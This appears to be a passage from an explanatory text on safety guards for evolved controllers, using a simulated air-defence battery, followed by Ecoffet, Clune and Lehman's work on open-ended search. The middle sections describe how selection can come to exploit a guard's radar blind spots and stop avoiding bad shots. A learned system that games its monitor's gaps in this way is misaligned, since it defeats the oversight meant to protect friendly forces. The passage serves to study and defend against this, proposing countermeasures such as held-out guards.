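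The stronger rule also brings back the delays that the evolved controllers avoided, so a battery with a good guard would probably let some attackers through, as the careful controller in the example did.

No guard of this kind covers every way a battery can harm its own side. It might shoot down an attacker over friendly troops, so that the wreckage hits them. It might also waste its missiles on distant targets and leave a friendly base undefended. The engineers could add a rule for each case they think of, but every new rule needs a reliable measurement and may block useful actions.

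### Should the guard be present during evolution?

If engineers add the guard only after evolution has finished, the controller will not have adapted to it. It may keep requesting a shot that the guard blocks while other attackers get through. The controller's earlier test results also no longer apply to the system that will go into service.

Evolving the controller with the guard in place solves this problem, because selection then favours controllers that perform well within the guard's limits. But it also removes the selection pressure against requesting bad shots. If a blocked shot doesn't lower the score, a controller that requests two bad shots in every raid can score as well as one that almost never requests any.

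This matters when the guard makes mistakes. If it fails to block one bad shot in 1,000, and the two kinds of error are independent, a controller that requests a bad shot once in 1,000 raids will hit a friendly aircraft about once in a million raids. A controller that requests two in every raid will hit a friendly aircraft about once in 500 raids, 2,000 times as often.

The errors may not stay independent, either, because the guard has become part of the evaluator and evolution can exploit it like any other part. If the guard's radar has a blind spot, controllers that fire into it have fewer shots blocked and may destroy more targets. Selection can then favour firing there without anyone intending it.

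Designers could subtract points each time the guard blocks a shot. This would encourage care where the guard works, but it would also increase the advantage of firing where the guard cannot detect a breach. It is better to use the simulator's record of which aircraft are friendly to penalise every bad shot the controller requests. Designers can also make the simulated guard fail at random, so controllers that rely on it lose points. For the final tests, they could add a second guard that has different sensors and was not used during evolution. If the second guard often blocks shots that the first allowed, the controller has probably adapted to the first guard's errors.

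### Control and creativity

All these methods rely on the designer knowing roughly what kind of controller the search will produce. The designer knows much less about this in *open-ended search*, which is meant to keep producing new kinds of design, as biological evolution has done, rather than improve one design towards a fixed goal.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, see a fundamental tension between creativity and control in open-ended search. They compare the designer, who sets only the incentives and the environment, to someone regulating an economy. The results can be so far removed from the designer's choices that the effects of even small changes are hard to predict.

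Ecoffet and colleagues use human intelligence as their main example. Biological evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control and pursue goals such as justice and art. The researchers regard much of this departure as good, which makes the problem harder, because a method that kept every product of the search tied to the original incentives could also prevent the most valuable results.

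Restricting candidates to readable rules would exclude the new designs that the search is meant to find. Verification programs handle only particular kinds of network, so the search may invent kinds that no existing program can analyse. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, a proof about its earlier weights no longer applies.

A runtime guard is less sensitive to these changes because it checks actions, regardless of how the agent chose them. But open-ended searches often involve many agents that affect one another, and a series of individually permitted actions can have a harmful result.

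Ecoffet and colleagues also raise the problem of keeping the search itself safe, since a genetic algorithm normally discards a dangerous candidate only after trying it. They propose a simple benchmark in which a search must find as many different behaviours as possible without trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. A guard could stop the robot before it reached the wall, but only because the designer already knows that walls are dangerous.

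The evidence from biology is mixed, so it supports few confident recommendations. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations. People released cane toads in Australia to deal with another problem, but the toads did not solve it and caused great ecological damage. Fox breeders can observe how each animal behaves before they choose the parents of the next generation, while the people who released the toads had no comparable way to observe the effect on a continent beforehand.
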